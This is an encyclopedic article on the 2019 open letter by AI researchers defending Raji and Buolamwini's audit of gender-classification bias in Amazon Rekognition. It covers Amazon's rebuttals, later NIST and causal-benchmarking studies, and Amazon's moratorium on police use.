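# The 2019 AI researchers' letter defending the audit of Amazon Rekognition

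## What the audit tested and what it found

In the spring of 2019, dozens of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter defending an outside test of Amazon Rekognition, the company's cloud service for analysing images and video. The test had shown that Rekognition misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and Amazon had publicly attacked the test. The signatories also called on Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software to police (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, Associated Press, 3 April).

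Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, ran the test. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing*, came out on 24 January 2019. They repeated an audit that Buolamwini had first run in 2017 and added two more companies. Much of the later quarrel was about what exactly the test measured.

### Analysing a face and recognising one

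Facial analysis software finds a face in a picture and estimates attributes such as the person's gender or age, or whether they are smiling. The audit covered only gender classification, in which the software labels a photographed face "male" or "female". AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tells developers that Rekognition's label is a prediction from appearance in one image and that they should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. In AWS's example, the software might label a male actor in a long wig and earrings as female.

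Facial recognition software matches faces in two ways. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, which is how a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching searches a database for the face in a picture, typically to identify a "person of interest", according to Security Magazine. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, a second try usually fixes the problem. A false match in a one-to-many search is more serious because it puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny, as a scientist at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has pointed out.

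Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a committee of Congress, treated facial recognition as one of several facial analysis tasks, while Amazon insisted on treating recognition and analysis as separate.

Both sorts of software can attach a confidence score to an answer. In sample output that AWS publishes, Rekognition labels a face "Male" with a confidence of 99.57. Users can choose a confidence threshold, the minimum score at which they accept the software's answer. A higher threshold should remove some wrong answers but leave more faces without an answer. A score of 99 does not by itself mean that 99 in 100 such answers are right. Someone has to check that by testing the software on faces whose correct labels are known, ideally for each group of people separately.

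Raji and Buolamwini ran a black-box audit, meaning that they worked only from the system's inputs and outputs, without seeing its code or training data. Like an ordinary developer renting the service, they sent in photographs and recorded what came back. An auditor who uses a product as its maker advertises it runs less risk of breaching the terms of service or American computer-misuse law, and the results reflect the model itself, with no customer's app in between. However, a black-box audit that shows which people a model misclassifies gives only limited evidence of why.

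### Gender Shades

The method came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Timnit Gebru was then at Microsoft, one of the companies tested. *Gender Shades* first criticized benchmarks, the sets of labelled photographs that researchers use to measure accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin types in two existing benchmarks and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a classifier could perform badly on them with little effect on its overall accuracy.

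So the two built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and the researchers chose populations from opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Using parliamentarians also helped because they are public figures whose pictures are on government websites under permissive licences.

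A surgical dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This split is crude, but it reduces the effect of labels that are one step off, a real possibility when the labeller has only a photograph. They labelled gender using names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The finished set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

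In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women with skin types associated with Blackness. Random guessing would have an error rate of about 50%.

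Differences between the photographs might explain the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and the Rwandan and Senegalese ones varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, which had 437 portraits with consistent lighting and pose and a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women wrong and made no mistakes on the other South African portraits. This is a decent control for photo quality, though only 91 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned. It does not show that skin colour caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that the companies' training photographs seldom included.

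### Why Amazon joined the list

Gender Shades had not covered Amazon, which was worth adding because it did business with the police. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents that its affiliates had obtained, mostly through public records requests. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the city of Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, both became Rekognition customers in 2017.

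Washington County used the service for one-to-many matching. It loaded about 300,000 mugshots and built a mobile app for deputies to search them. An Associated Press story carried by WHYY, *ACLU: Amazon shouldn't sell face-recognition tech to police*, put the price at $400 to load the photographs and $6 a month after that. Older vendors had charged police departments tens of thousands of dollars for such systems. A year after signing up, deputies were running about 20 searches a day, for instance to identify burglary suspects from shop cameras.

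Orlando's project was more ambitious and much less clear. Ranju Das, who led Rekognition, told a developer conference in Seoul that cameras around the city streamed video to Amazon, which searched it in real time against a collection of faces. The Orlando police called this a pilot and said they were not using it in investigations or in any public space at the time. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. According to WHYY's *Orlando Police testing Amazon's real-time facial recognition*, neither Amazon nor the police would give an interview.

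In July the ACLU ran its own test, on face matching, described in Snow (2018), *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The group loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default match settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress, about 5%, to photographs of other people. People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the rest. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance, but the rate for members of colour is based on about eleven false matches.

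Amazon objected to the threshold, a default setting that counted any similarity score of 80% or more as a match. *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (Singer, 2018) reports a company spokeswoman as saying that Amazon recommended 95% to police departments and that police almost always have a person review the candidates. This is a fair point against treating 5% as the error rate of a careful police force, but it is weaker as a description of what police did. The Washington County sheriff's office later said that it neither set nor used a threshold, according to Biometric Update. By then, Amazon had raised its recommendation to police to 99%.

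### The run of 21 August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether publicly naming companies gets them to fix their products, so they retested the three companies in Gender Shades. All three had received the findings in December 2017, about two months before the public launch that named them, and had since released new versions. For comparison, the auditors added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. They tested all five services on 21 August 2018. They had kept the PPB private between the two audits so that no company could simply train on it, though a determined company could have rebuilt it from the published description.

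Each portrait went to each service, and the auditors compared the label that came back with the correct one. Whichever label had the higher confidence score counted as the answer, however narrow the margin. If a service found no face in a portrait, they left that portrait out of its results. The error rate for a subgroup S, say darker-skinned women, is then

err(S) = (faces in S with the wrong label) ÷ (faces in S with any label)

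Leaving out undetected faces favors the companies, because failing to detect a dark face does not raise a service's error rate. Buolamwini began studying the subject because facial analysis software did not detect her own face until she put on a white mask. Counting every answer is strict, because an error counts in full even when the service reports low confidence. This rule can make a large difference. When IBM repeated the test, it counted only answers above 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% the auditors found by counting every answer.

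However, a high threshold on IBM's system would have excluded darker-skinned women's faces more than anyone else's. When Buolamwini and Gebru plotted the system's confidence scores in 2017, those for lighter-skinned people were close to 1, while those for darker-skinned women ranged down to about 0.75.

The table gives the results. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's highest and lowest subgroup error rates.

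| Service | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | about 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | about 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | about 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 | 6.60% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | 8.66% |

Rekognition mislabelled 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos mislabelled 22.50%. Neither made any mistakes on the lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and Face++ had closed most of their gaps and IBM had closed about half of its gap, but all five services still did worst on darker-skinned women.

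An overall error rate of 8.66% does not sound alarming. It is a weighted average, in which each subgroup's error rate counts in proportion to the subgroup's share of the test set:

err(all) = sum over subgroups of (share of S) × err(S)

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the PPB, and Rekognition's error rate for them was 31.37%. They therefore account for about 6.7 points of its 8.66% overall error rate, or about 85 of some 110 mistakes. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy of 91% could not have known this. The failure would be even harder to see on a less balanced set than the PPB. If IBM's 2017 classifier kept the same error rate for each subgroup but was tested on faces with the make-up of IJB-A, its overall error rate would fall from 12.1% to about 5%.

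The test set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance might move Amazon's 31% error rate for them by five or six points in either direction. That would account for little of the gap with lighter-skinned men. The sample doesn't show how Rekognition would have done on other kinds of pictures. It consisted of posed official portraits, which should be easy to classify, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

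Amazon's overall error in August 2018 fell between those of Microsoft (6.3%) and Face++ (10.0%) in May 2017. "Amazon was where their competitors were a year ago," Buolamwini told O'Brien. The comparison is accurate for those dates, but nobody had run Rekognition on the PPB in 2017, so Amazon's rate of improvement, if any, is unknown.

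## Amazon's objections and the researchers' replies

Amazon answered within days. In a January 2019 AWS blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, called the paper misleading and its conclusions false. He argued that facial analysis and facial recognition rely on different technology and different training data, so errors in gender labels do not show how well Rekognition matches faces for police. He also argued that the right confidence threshold depends on the use. Someone searching a photo catalogue for sunglasses can tolerate a few bad results, but police looking for a person of interest should accept only matches that score 99% or more, and then only as one piece of evidence. Wood objected that the auditors had not stated a threshold and had tested a version that Amazon had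 since replaced. He added that Amazon could not find the same bias in a larger test of its own.

Michael Punke, vice president for global public policy at AWS, went further in a February post on the company's blog, *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. He wrote that the testers had used the service improperly in every outside test, and that when Amazon repeated the tests, facial recognition removed bias compared with manual work. He gave no figures for this. Most of his post proposed rules for a national law, including human review of police matches, a 99% threshold and regular public reports by police on how they use the technology.

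Both men pointed out that Amazon had received no reports of police misuse in more than two years. That is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because American police departments do not report how their facial recognition systems perform, as Buolamwini later told Congress. Amazon also would not tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds its clients used.

### The letter

Buolamwini's testimony gives the letter's title as *On Recent Research Auditing Commercial Facial Analysis Technology* and its date as March 2019, but the press first reported it on 3 April. That day, Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Tech By Turing Award Winner* (2019) reported 26 signatories, while Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* reported at least 25. Later in April, Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reported about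 45. There were 73 by the time the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published its analysis *About-Face*.

Besides Bengio, the signatories included Anima Anandkumar, formerly a principal scientist at AWS, and researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Intel. Some signatories had a stake in the dispute. Some worked for companies that used or sold facial recognition, and Gebru, who also signed, had co-written Gender Shades. Anandkumar said in Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* that the letter's technical nature had persuaded her.

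In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, the signatories asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police because "legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place". That reason would apply even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini had begun her reply to Wood with a similar argument, that even very accurate facial recognition lends itself to mass surveillance. Punke also wanted legislation, but he rejected a halt in the meantime: "New technology should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse."

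In the letter, the researchers also warned of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves. They criticised Rekognition for offering only two gender labels, citing Os Keyes, who had found that few studies of automatic gender recognition took transgender people into account. This criticism also applies to the audit, since Raji and Buolamwini scored the software against the same two labels.

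### Does bias in gender labels bear on face matching?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sided with Wood. In its *Note to Press*, ITIF accepted that some facial analysis software did worse on darker and female faces, but objected that *The New York Times* had used a study of gender classification to cast doubt on software for identifying suspects. Police, it added, do not use such software to determine the gender of the people they meet.

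The signatories replied that many machine learning researchers regard recognition as one kind of facial analysis, and that developers can train facial analysis models on recognition data. How closely the two are related depends on how a company builds its system. In any case, they wrote, "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other". Buolamwini disagreed that police had no use for gender labels, which can narrow a search. She later told Congress about a press investigation that found IBM had equipped New York police to search video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. That shows a police market for facial analysis, but it isn't evidence about Amazon's customers.

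Better evidence came in December 2019 from NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Grother and colleagues agreed with Wood about the technology. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of the classes its developers built in. A recognition algorithm, which has no such classes, turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. Grother and colleagues complained that people had widely cited two gender audits, including Raji and Buolamwini's, against facial recognition, which neither audit had tested. But their vocabulary was closer to the letter's, since they used "face analysis" as an umbrella term that covers recognition.

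They then found large demographic gaps in recognition too. False positives, in which software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men. False negatives, in which software misses a genuine match, usually varied by a factor of less than three. However, several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, and some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

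CPO Magazine's *NIST Face Recognition Study Finds That Algorithms Vary Greatly* pointed out that Rekognition was not among the 189 algorithms NIST tested. The results therefore cannot show that Amazon's face matching was biased, and because the algorithms varied so much, an industry pattern is a poor guide to any one product. Wood was right that nobody can convert a 31% error rate in gender labels into a rate of false matches. But the signatories had claimed only a "cause for concern", which was reasonable because most of the algorithms NIST tested performed differently across demographic groups and Amazon had published no comparable breakdown for its own.

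### The 99% threshold

The 99% confidence threshold that Wood and Punke repeated was Amazon's advice to police for matching faces, which the audit did not test. However, ITIF quoted a separate line in Amazon's documentation that also recommended at least 99% for facial attributes when a wrong classification could harm the people pictured. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer regardless of confidence, which departed from Amazon's advice for sensitive uses but not from any rule for ordinary ones.

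ITIF argued that the audit's error rates were inflated because it had not used a 99% threshold. At that threshold, IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 16.97%. (ITIF wrongly attributed the higher figure to the first audit.) The comparison gives the argument some support, but IBM had assembled its own photographs from the published description of the PPB, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

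A threshold can also lower the error rate by leaving out the difficult faces. In an invented example, software labels 100 faces and gets 30 wrong. Its user then sets a threshold that only 35 of the answers meet, 30 right and 5 wrong. The error rate falls from 30% to about 14%, but 65 faces now have no answer, including 40 that the software had labelled correctly. Wood wrote that Rekognition's results were much different at the recommended confidence level, but he did not give the error rate for darker-skinned women or the share of faces left unanswered at that level.

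Amazon's advice on the threshold for police matches had also changed. POGO found that an example in an Amazon blog post used 85%, and that Amazon recommended 95% and then 99% after the ACLU published its test of members of Congress. The Washington County sheriff's office, whose work Amazon praised as a good example, used no threshold. According to Business Insider, *The Washington Post* found that deputies received five possible matches per search, however low the scores, and did not see the scores. Wood defended the practice on Twitter, saying that people reviewed every lead. An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who went below 99% were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. Soon afterwards, Punke again recommended 99%.

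The sheriff's office had reason to be wary of a high threshold. One of its own slides contained a correct match that scored 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. Grother and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a hypothetical threshold that produces false matches at the intended rate of 1 in 5,000 for one group but 1 in 1,000 for another. The operator can raise the threshold until the second group also reaches 1 in 5,000, but the software will then miss more genuine matches in both groups.

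With no threshold, a search returns candidates even if the person isn't in the database, so avoiding a misidentification depends on whoever reviews them. Chris Adzima of the sheriff's office told O'Brien that because a human made the final decision, the software's bias did not carry over into any action. That is too confident, because Grother and colleagues cite studies in which people compared faces poorly, and in which accuracy depended on the demographics of both the reviewer and the faces. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, would make reviewers' mistakes more likely.

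Amazon's complaint about the missing threshold in the gender test was fair. The company's appeal to its recommendation for police was much weaker, because it did not require its own police client to follow it.

### Was the version outdated?

The auditors tested Rekognition on 21 August 2018. Exactly three months later, AWS (2018) announced an update that included better gender labels. The audit paper came out two months after the update. Wood called the tested version outdated, and ITIF accused the press of confusing the past with the present.

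Buolamwini answered that customers sometimes keep using old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one. When Amazon improved gender identification again in March 2019, customers did not all get the new model at once. It became the default in Amazon's public cloud regions, but the separate cloud for US government customers was to get it some weeks later, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon launches accuracy enhancements to face analysis features of Rekognition*.

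Wood was right that the audit describes Rekognition as it was in August 2018, and the January 2019 product may well have been better. But an improvement in November does not make the August result false, and developers who used the service that summer got the model that the auditors tested. Amazon could have shown whether the new version was better by running it on the same portraits, or a closely matched set, and publishing its errors in classifying gender for each subgroup, but Wood's post contains no such figures.

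### Amazon's own tests

Wood offered two other results instead. In one test, Amazon tried gender classification in the latest version of Rekognition on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This result deserves more weight than Amazon's critics gave it, because a 31% error rate for African American women would have meant about 310 mistakes in a group of 1,000, which any sensible statistical test would detect.

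The November update may have fixed most of the problem, Amazon's photographs may have been easier than the parliamentary portraits, or a threshold may have removed the hard cases. Ethnic categories could also have hidden part of a gap, because skin colour varies widely within an ethnic group. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the signatories made this last point and objected that Wood had used ethnicity, a social construct, as a substitute for skin type. Buolamwini complained that Amazon had not disclosed enough about its test images for anyone to check them for bias. Without the images, the settings and the error rates, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

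Amazon's other test was of face matching. It compared photographs from parliamentary websites with MegaFace, a collection of a million images, and found no false matches at 99% confidence. This result is relevant to the ACLU's test but not to an audit of gender labels. Wood did not say how many parliamentary photographs were used or how often Rekognition missed genuine matches. The miss rate matters because software that rejected every pair would also produce no false matches. The result also depends on whose faces are in the collection. Grother and colleagues found that false matches are more common between people of the same sex, age and race, so a Senegalese parliamentarian is unlikely to be falsely matched in a collection with few West Africans.

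### Who could repeat the audit, and who refused to cooperate?

Wood wrote that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the audit's results. Punke added that the outside groups had refused to make their "training data and testing parameters" public. The complaint about training data was mistaken, because the auditors had not trained a model. The signatories replied that the test photographs were available under a licence from the Gender Shades website, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not license them, had obtained comparable results by following the paper's instructions. POGO called Punke's claim false because the method had been public for about a year.

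POGO was right about the method but less clearly right about the photographs. Some companies could not accept the licence for the photographs, so they were not quite publicly available, and the auditors had withheld them from all companies until after the August 2018 run. But Amazon released less about its own two tests than Raji and Buolamwini did about theirs. Outsiders also could not download Rekognition for independent testing because, as Wood explained, it ran only on Amazon's cloud. He said the company would welcome work with NIST on tests suited to the service.

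Each side also accused the other of not engaging. Wood said the researchers had neither acknowledged nor accepted Amazon's direct offers to discuss the results and collaborate. O'Brien reports that Buolamwini emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in the summer of 2018, and that Amazon responded by attacking her methods. Both accounts may be true, since they concern different moments, and it is unclear who first declined to talk. If Buolamwini wrote before 21 August, her email could not have included the Rekognition results, so it does not show that Amazon got the private warning that IBM, Microsoft and Face++ had received before Gender Shades. IBM's chief research scientist, Ruchir Puri, told O'Brien that he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away" and described a fruitful relationship since.

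### Does skin colour itself cause the errors?

The following year, four researchers who all had ties to AWS raised a more serious scientific challenge. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) argued that collections of real photographs cannot show why software fails, because traits occur together. In the PPB, for example, almost no lighter-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that uses short hair to identify men will therefore make more mistakes on darker-skinned women, even if it doesn't use skin tone.

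To separate the two, they used an image generator to create artificial faces in sets of eight. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance, and kept other features as constant as the generator allowed. They made 1,000 sets. Paid annotators judged every image, five to each attribute, and these judgements served as the correct labels, whatever the generator had aimed for. After removing children and faces that looked fake or ambiguous, the researchers had 5,335 images. They then estimated the influence of each attribute with a logistic regression, which has the form

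log odds of an error = b₀ + b₁ × (dark skin) + b₂ × (short hair) + b₃ × (female) + …

Here b₁ is the change in the log odds of a mistake when skin goes from light to dark and everything else in the equation stays the same.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers. On a copy of the PPB, both did much worse on darker-skinned women, just as the commercial services had. On the artificial faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender mattered. If that is right, developers would do better to add pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race to the training data, rather than more pictures of dark-skinned women.

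In the experiment, the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, and the annotators had not recorded earrings. The researchers acknowledged this flaw, which bears directly on their main result because the earrings may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify. They also chose not to test commercial systems, which can change without notice, so they did not show what caused Rekognition's errors.

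Their argument also does not reduce the error rates in the audit. If the software labels a woman a man because of her hair, the label is still wrong, and a buyer needs to know if such errors fall mostly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had already said that differences in how women present their gender might explain part of the pattern. Microsoft's service had almost closed its gap on the same portraits, even though the women's hair was the same.

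Two of the four later applied the approach to facial recognition. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated pairs of artificial faces, asked people how alike the identities looked, and compared the answers with those of three research models. This time the models' accuracy did vary by race, and was lower on Black and East Asian faces.

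## Amazon's moratorium on police use

Amazon did not do what the letter asked and kept selling face matching to police for another fourteen months, while calling for federal rules like those Punke had proposed. In February 2020 Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, defended those sales in a *Frontline* television documentary. According to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*, he argued that the organizations that keep communities safe must have access to the most sophisticated technology. He welcomed regulation, repeated that Amazon had no reports of police misuse, and said that the vast majority of police departments followed Amazon's guidance. It is unclear how Amazon could know this, since it would not say whether it tracked its clients' thresholds.

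Only months before the moratorium, Amazon tightened its rules for police use of Rekognition. In its 2022 proxy statement, a document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, Amazon wrote that it had consulted police customers and civil society groups in early 2020 and then revised its legal terms. The new terms required any law enforcement agency that used Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose that use publicly and summarise its safeguards.

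### The statement of 10 June 2020

Amazon announced the reversal in an unsigned two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company suspended "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" for one year but exempted groups that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims or return missing children to their families. It named Marinus Analytics, Thorn and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children only as examples, leaving the exemption open to other groups. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, pointed out that Marinus works with law enforcement to rescue trafficking victims.

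In the other paragraph, Amazon wrote that it had long advocated stronger rules and that Congress now appeared ready to work on them. It hoped a year might give Congress enough time to act, and it offered to help.

The post does not mention bias, accuracy or Raji and Buolamwini's audit. The Nation Thailand's *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year* (2020) noted that Amazon also did not mention the nationwide protests at the time or the death of George Floyd, the Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer had killed on 25 May.

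### Why Amazon changed course

The only reason Amazon gave concerned Congress, so other accounts of its motives are based on either the order of events or statements by people outside the company.

The pressure had begun two years earlier. By the summer of 2018, a coalition of 70 civil rights, religious and community organizations, a group of shareholders, and hundreds of thousands of petition signers had asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to governments, according to Privacy SOS, a blog of the ACLU of Massachusetts. Amazon employees then publicly asked Bezos to end the police sales and asked for more information about the company's contracts with police departments and with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The audit and the letter followed in early 2019. Amazon kept selling the technology throughout, then stopped sixteen days after Floyd's murder.

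The delay is good evidence that the audit, the letter and the campaigns were not enough by themselves, but it does not make them irrelevant. People who were angry about police violence needed a reason to connect it with a particular Amazon product, and the ACLU and the auditors had supplied one. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* cited the finding about gender labels on darker skin when explaining the announcement, and Vanian cited the ACLU's test on members of Congress. This coverage shows how the press understood the decision, but it is weaker evidence of how Amazon's executives reached it.

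Campaigners credited different causes. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* called Buolamwini and Raji's research instrumental in revealing the bias, and attributed the move to years of pressure from civil society groups and investors. Crockford, who directed the technology programme at the ACLU of Massachusetts, wrote that Amazon and Microsoft had rebuffed the campaign and continued as usual until the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed. I take this account seriously because Crockford had worked on the campaign and had good reason to credit it with the result.

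Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser and fellow at Harvard, explained the moratorium by pointing to IBM, which had told Congress two days before Amazon's post that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* quotes Nkonde as saying that IBM's move "put Amazon in political danger" even though IBM was not a big player. Congress was then considering a police reform bill that, according to Michigan Public (2020), would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with police body cameras. Nkonde's explanation fits Amazon's post best, since the only motive Amazon gave was that Congress "appears ready" to legislate.

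The dates don't show how much the protests, the bill and IBM's exit each contributed to Amazon's decision, because all three came within about two weeks and the protests had prompted the bill. Most likely, the protests and the threat of legislation forced the decision, IBM's exit made it awkward for Amazon to keep selling to police, and earlier research and campaigning had made Rekognition an obvious target. The loss of revenue probably did little to deter Amazon, since Washington County was paying about $6 a month.

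### What IBM and Microsoft promised

IBM went furthest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress on 8 June that the company would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software to police or anyone else, and he gave no date for resuming. CRN reports that he also opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and proposed a national discussion of "whether and how" police should use it.

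Microsoft came last, on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling the technology to police and had no plans to do so until there was a national law. VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition* reported that over 250 Microsoft employees had urged the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to end contracts with police altogether.

Amazon's promise had the weakest terms of the three. IBM's covered every customer and Microsoft's depended on a law, whereas Amazon's covered only police and expired after a year whether or not Congress had acted. But IBM had little market share to give up, and Microsoft said it had no police sales to stop, while Amazon was suspending sales that Jassy had defended on television four months before. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* observed that other companies continued to serve police.

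### What the moratorium covers

The moratorium in AWS's service terms is narrower than the one Amazon announced. It covers use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use the feature to help identify or locate missing persons.

The moratorium covers only Rekognition's "face comparison", Amazon's name for facial recognition. Police could still use Rekognition for facial analysis, including gender classification, the only function the audit tested. They could also use it to search pictures for cars or guns. The moratorium does not cover facial recognition in other Amazon products, such as Ring doorbells.

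It is less clear which agencies count as police departments. AWS has separate rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency", which it defines as a government entity whose primary purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. Before such an agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must independently examine the evidence. The agency must also train its staff and disclose its use of facial recognition to the public. It must get a warrant or another independent review before using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of one person, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm.

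These rules govern face comparison in criminal investigations, which police departments are supposed to have stopped doing. AWS does not explain the discrepancy. It may think that some law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI, are not police departments, or the rules may date from the early 2020 revision and be meant for use after the moratorium ends. The rules also set no minimum confidence threshold, although Wood and Punke had emphasized 99%. Another clause does require customers to comply with Amazon's technical documentation.

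Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms to find when the narrower wording appeared. A copy from 24 June 2020, two weeks after Amazon announced a pause on police use of its facial recognition, did not mention a moratorium. The phrase about criminal investigations was there from 26 June. The written moratorium was therefore narrower than the pause announced sixteen days earlier, although Amazon had not weakened an existing clause. Readers of the original post had no way of knowing about the limit.

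### The extension, and the FBI

The year ended without a federal law. On 18 May 2021 Amazon confirmed that the moratorium would continue "until further notice" but did not elaborate, according to the Agence France-Presse story *Amazon to Extend Ban on Police Use of Face Recognition Tech*, published by Courthouse News. A week earlier, a coalition including Fight for the Future and MediaJustice had launched the Eyes on Amazon campaign to demand a permanent end to sales to police, Common Dreams (2021) reported. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU (2021) argued that police use posed the same threats as the year before and that the technology had already led to false arrests of Black men.

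In June 2020, Evan Greer of Fight for the Future called the moratorium a public relations stunt and predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for rules that would let it profit. The extension counts somewhat against that prediction, since Amazon did not lift the moratorium when the year ended. But Amazon also dropped the only end date it had given and set no condition for lifting the moratorium, which now lasts as long as Amazon likes.

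In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a project using Rekognition. The Justice Department had listed the project, named Tyr, in an inventory of its AI systems. According to the entry, the FBI would customise the software to review lawfully acquired images and video for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". On 26 January the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium (S.T.O.P., 2024).

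The evidence does not prove this. The inventory entry did not mention facial recognition, and a customer can use Rekognition to detect objects without permission to use the functions that process faces. But "other identifying information" could easily include faces. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies, whether the company had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could use those functions through the FBI. A spokesperson replied that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false", that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. This did not answer any of the three questions. The FBI declined to comment.

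### Charles Forrest's claims

Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS, took the company to an employment tribunal in Britain after it dismissed him in 2023. He alleges that AWS sold Rekognition to British police despite the moratorium, and that it sold facial recognition indirectly to Russia in breach of sanctions. Amazon denies both allegations and says it dismissed him for gross misconduct.

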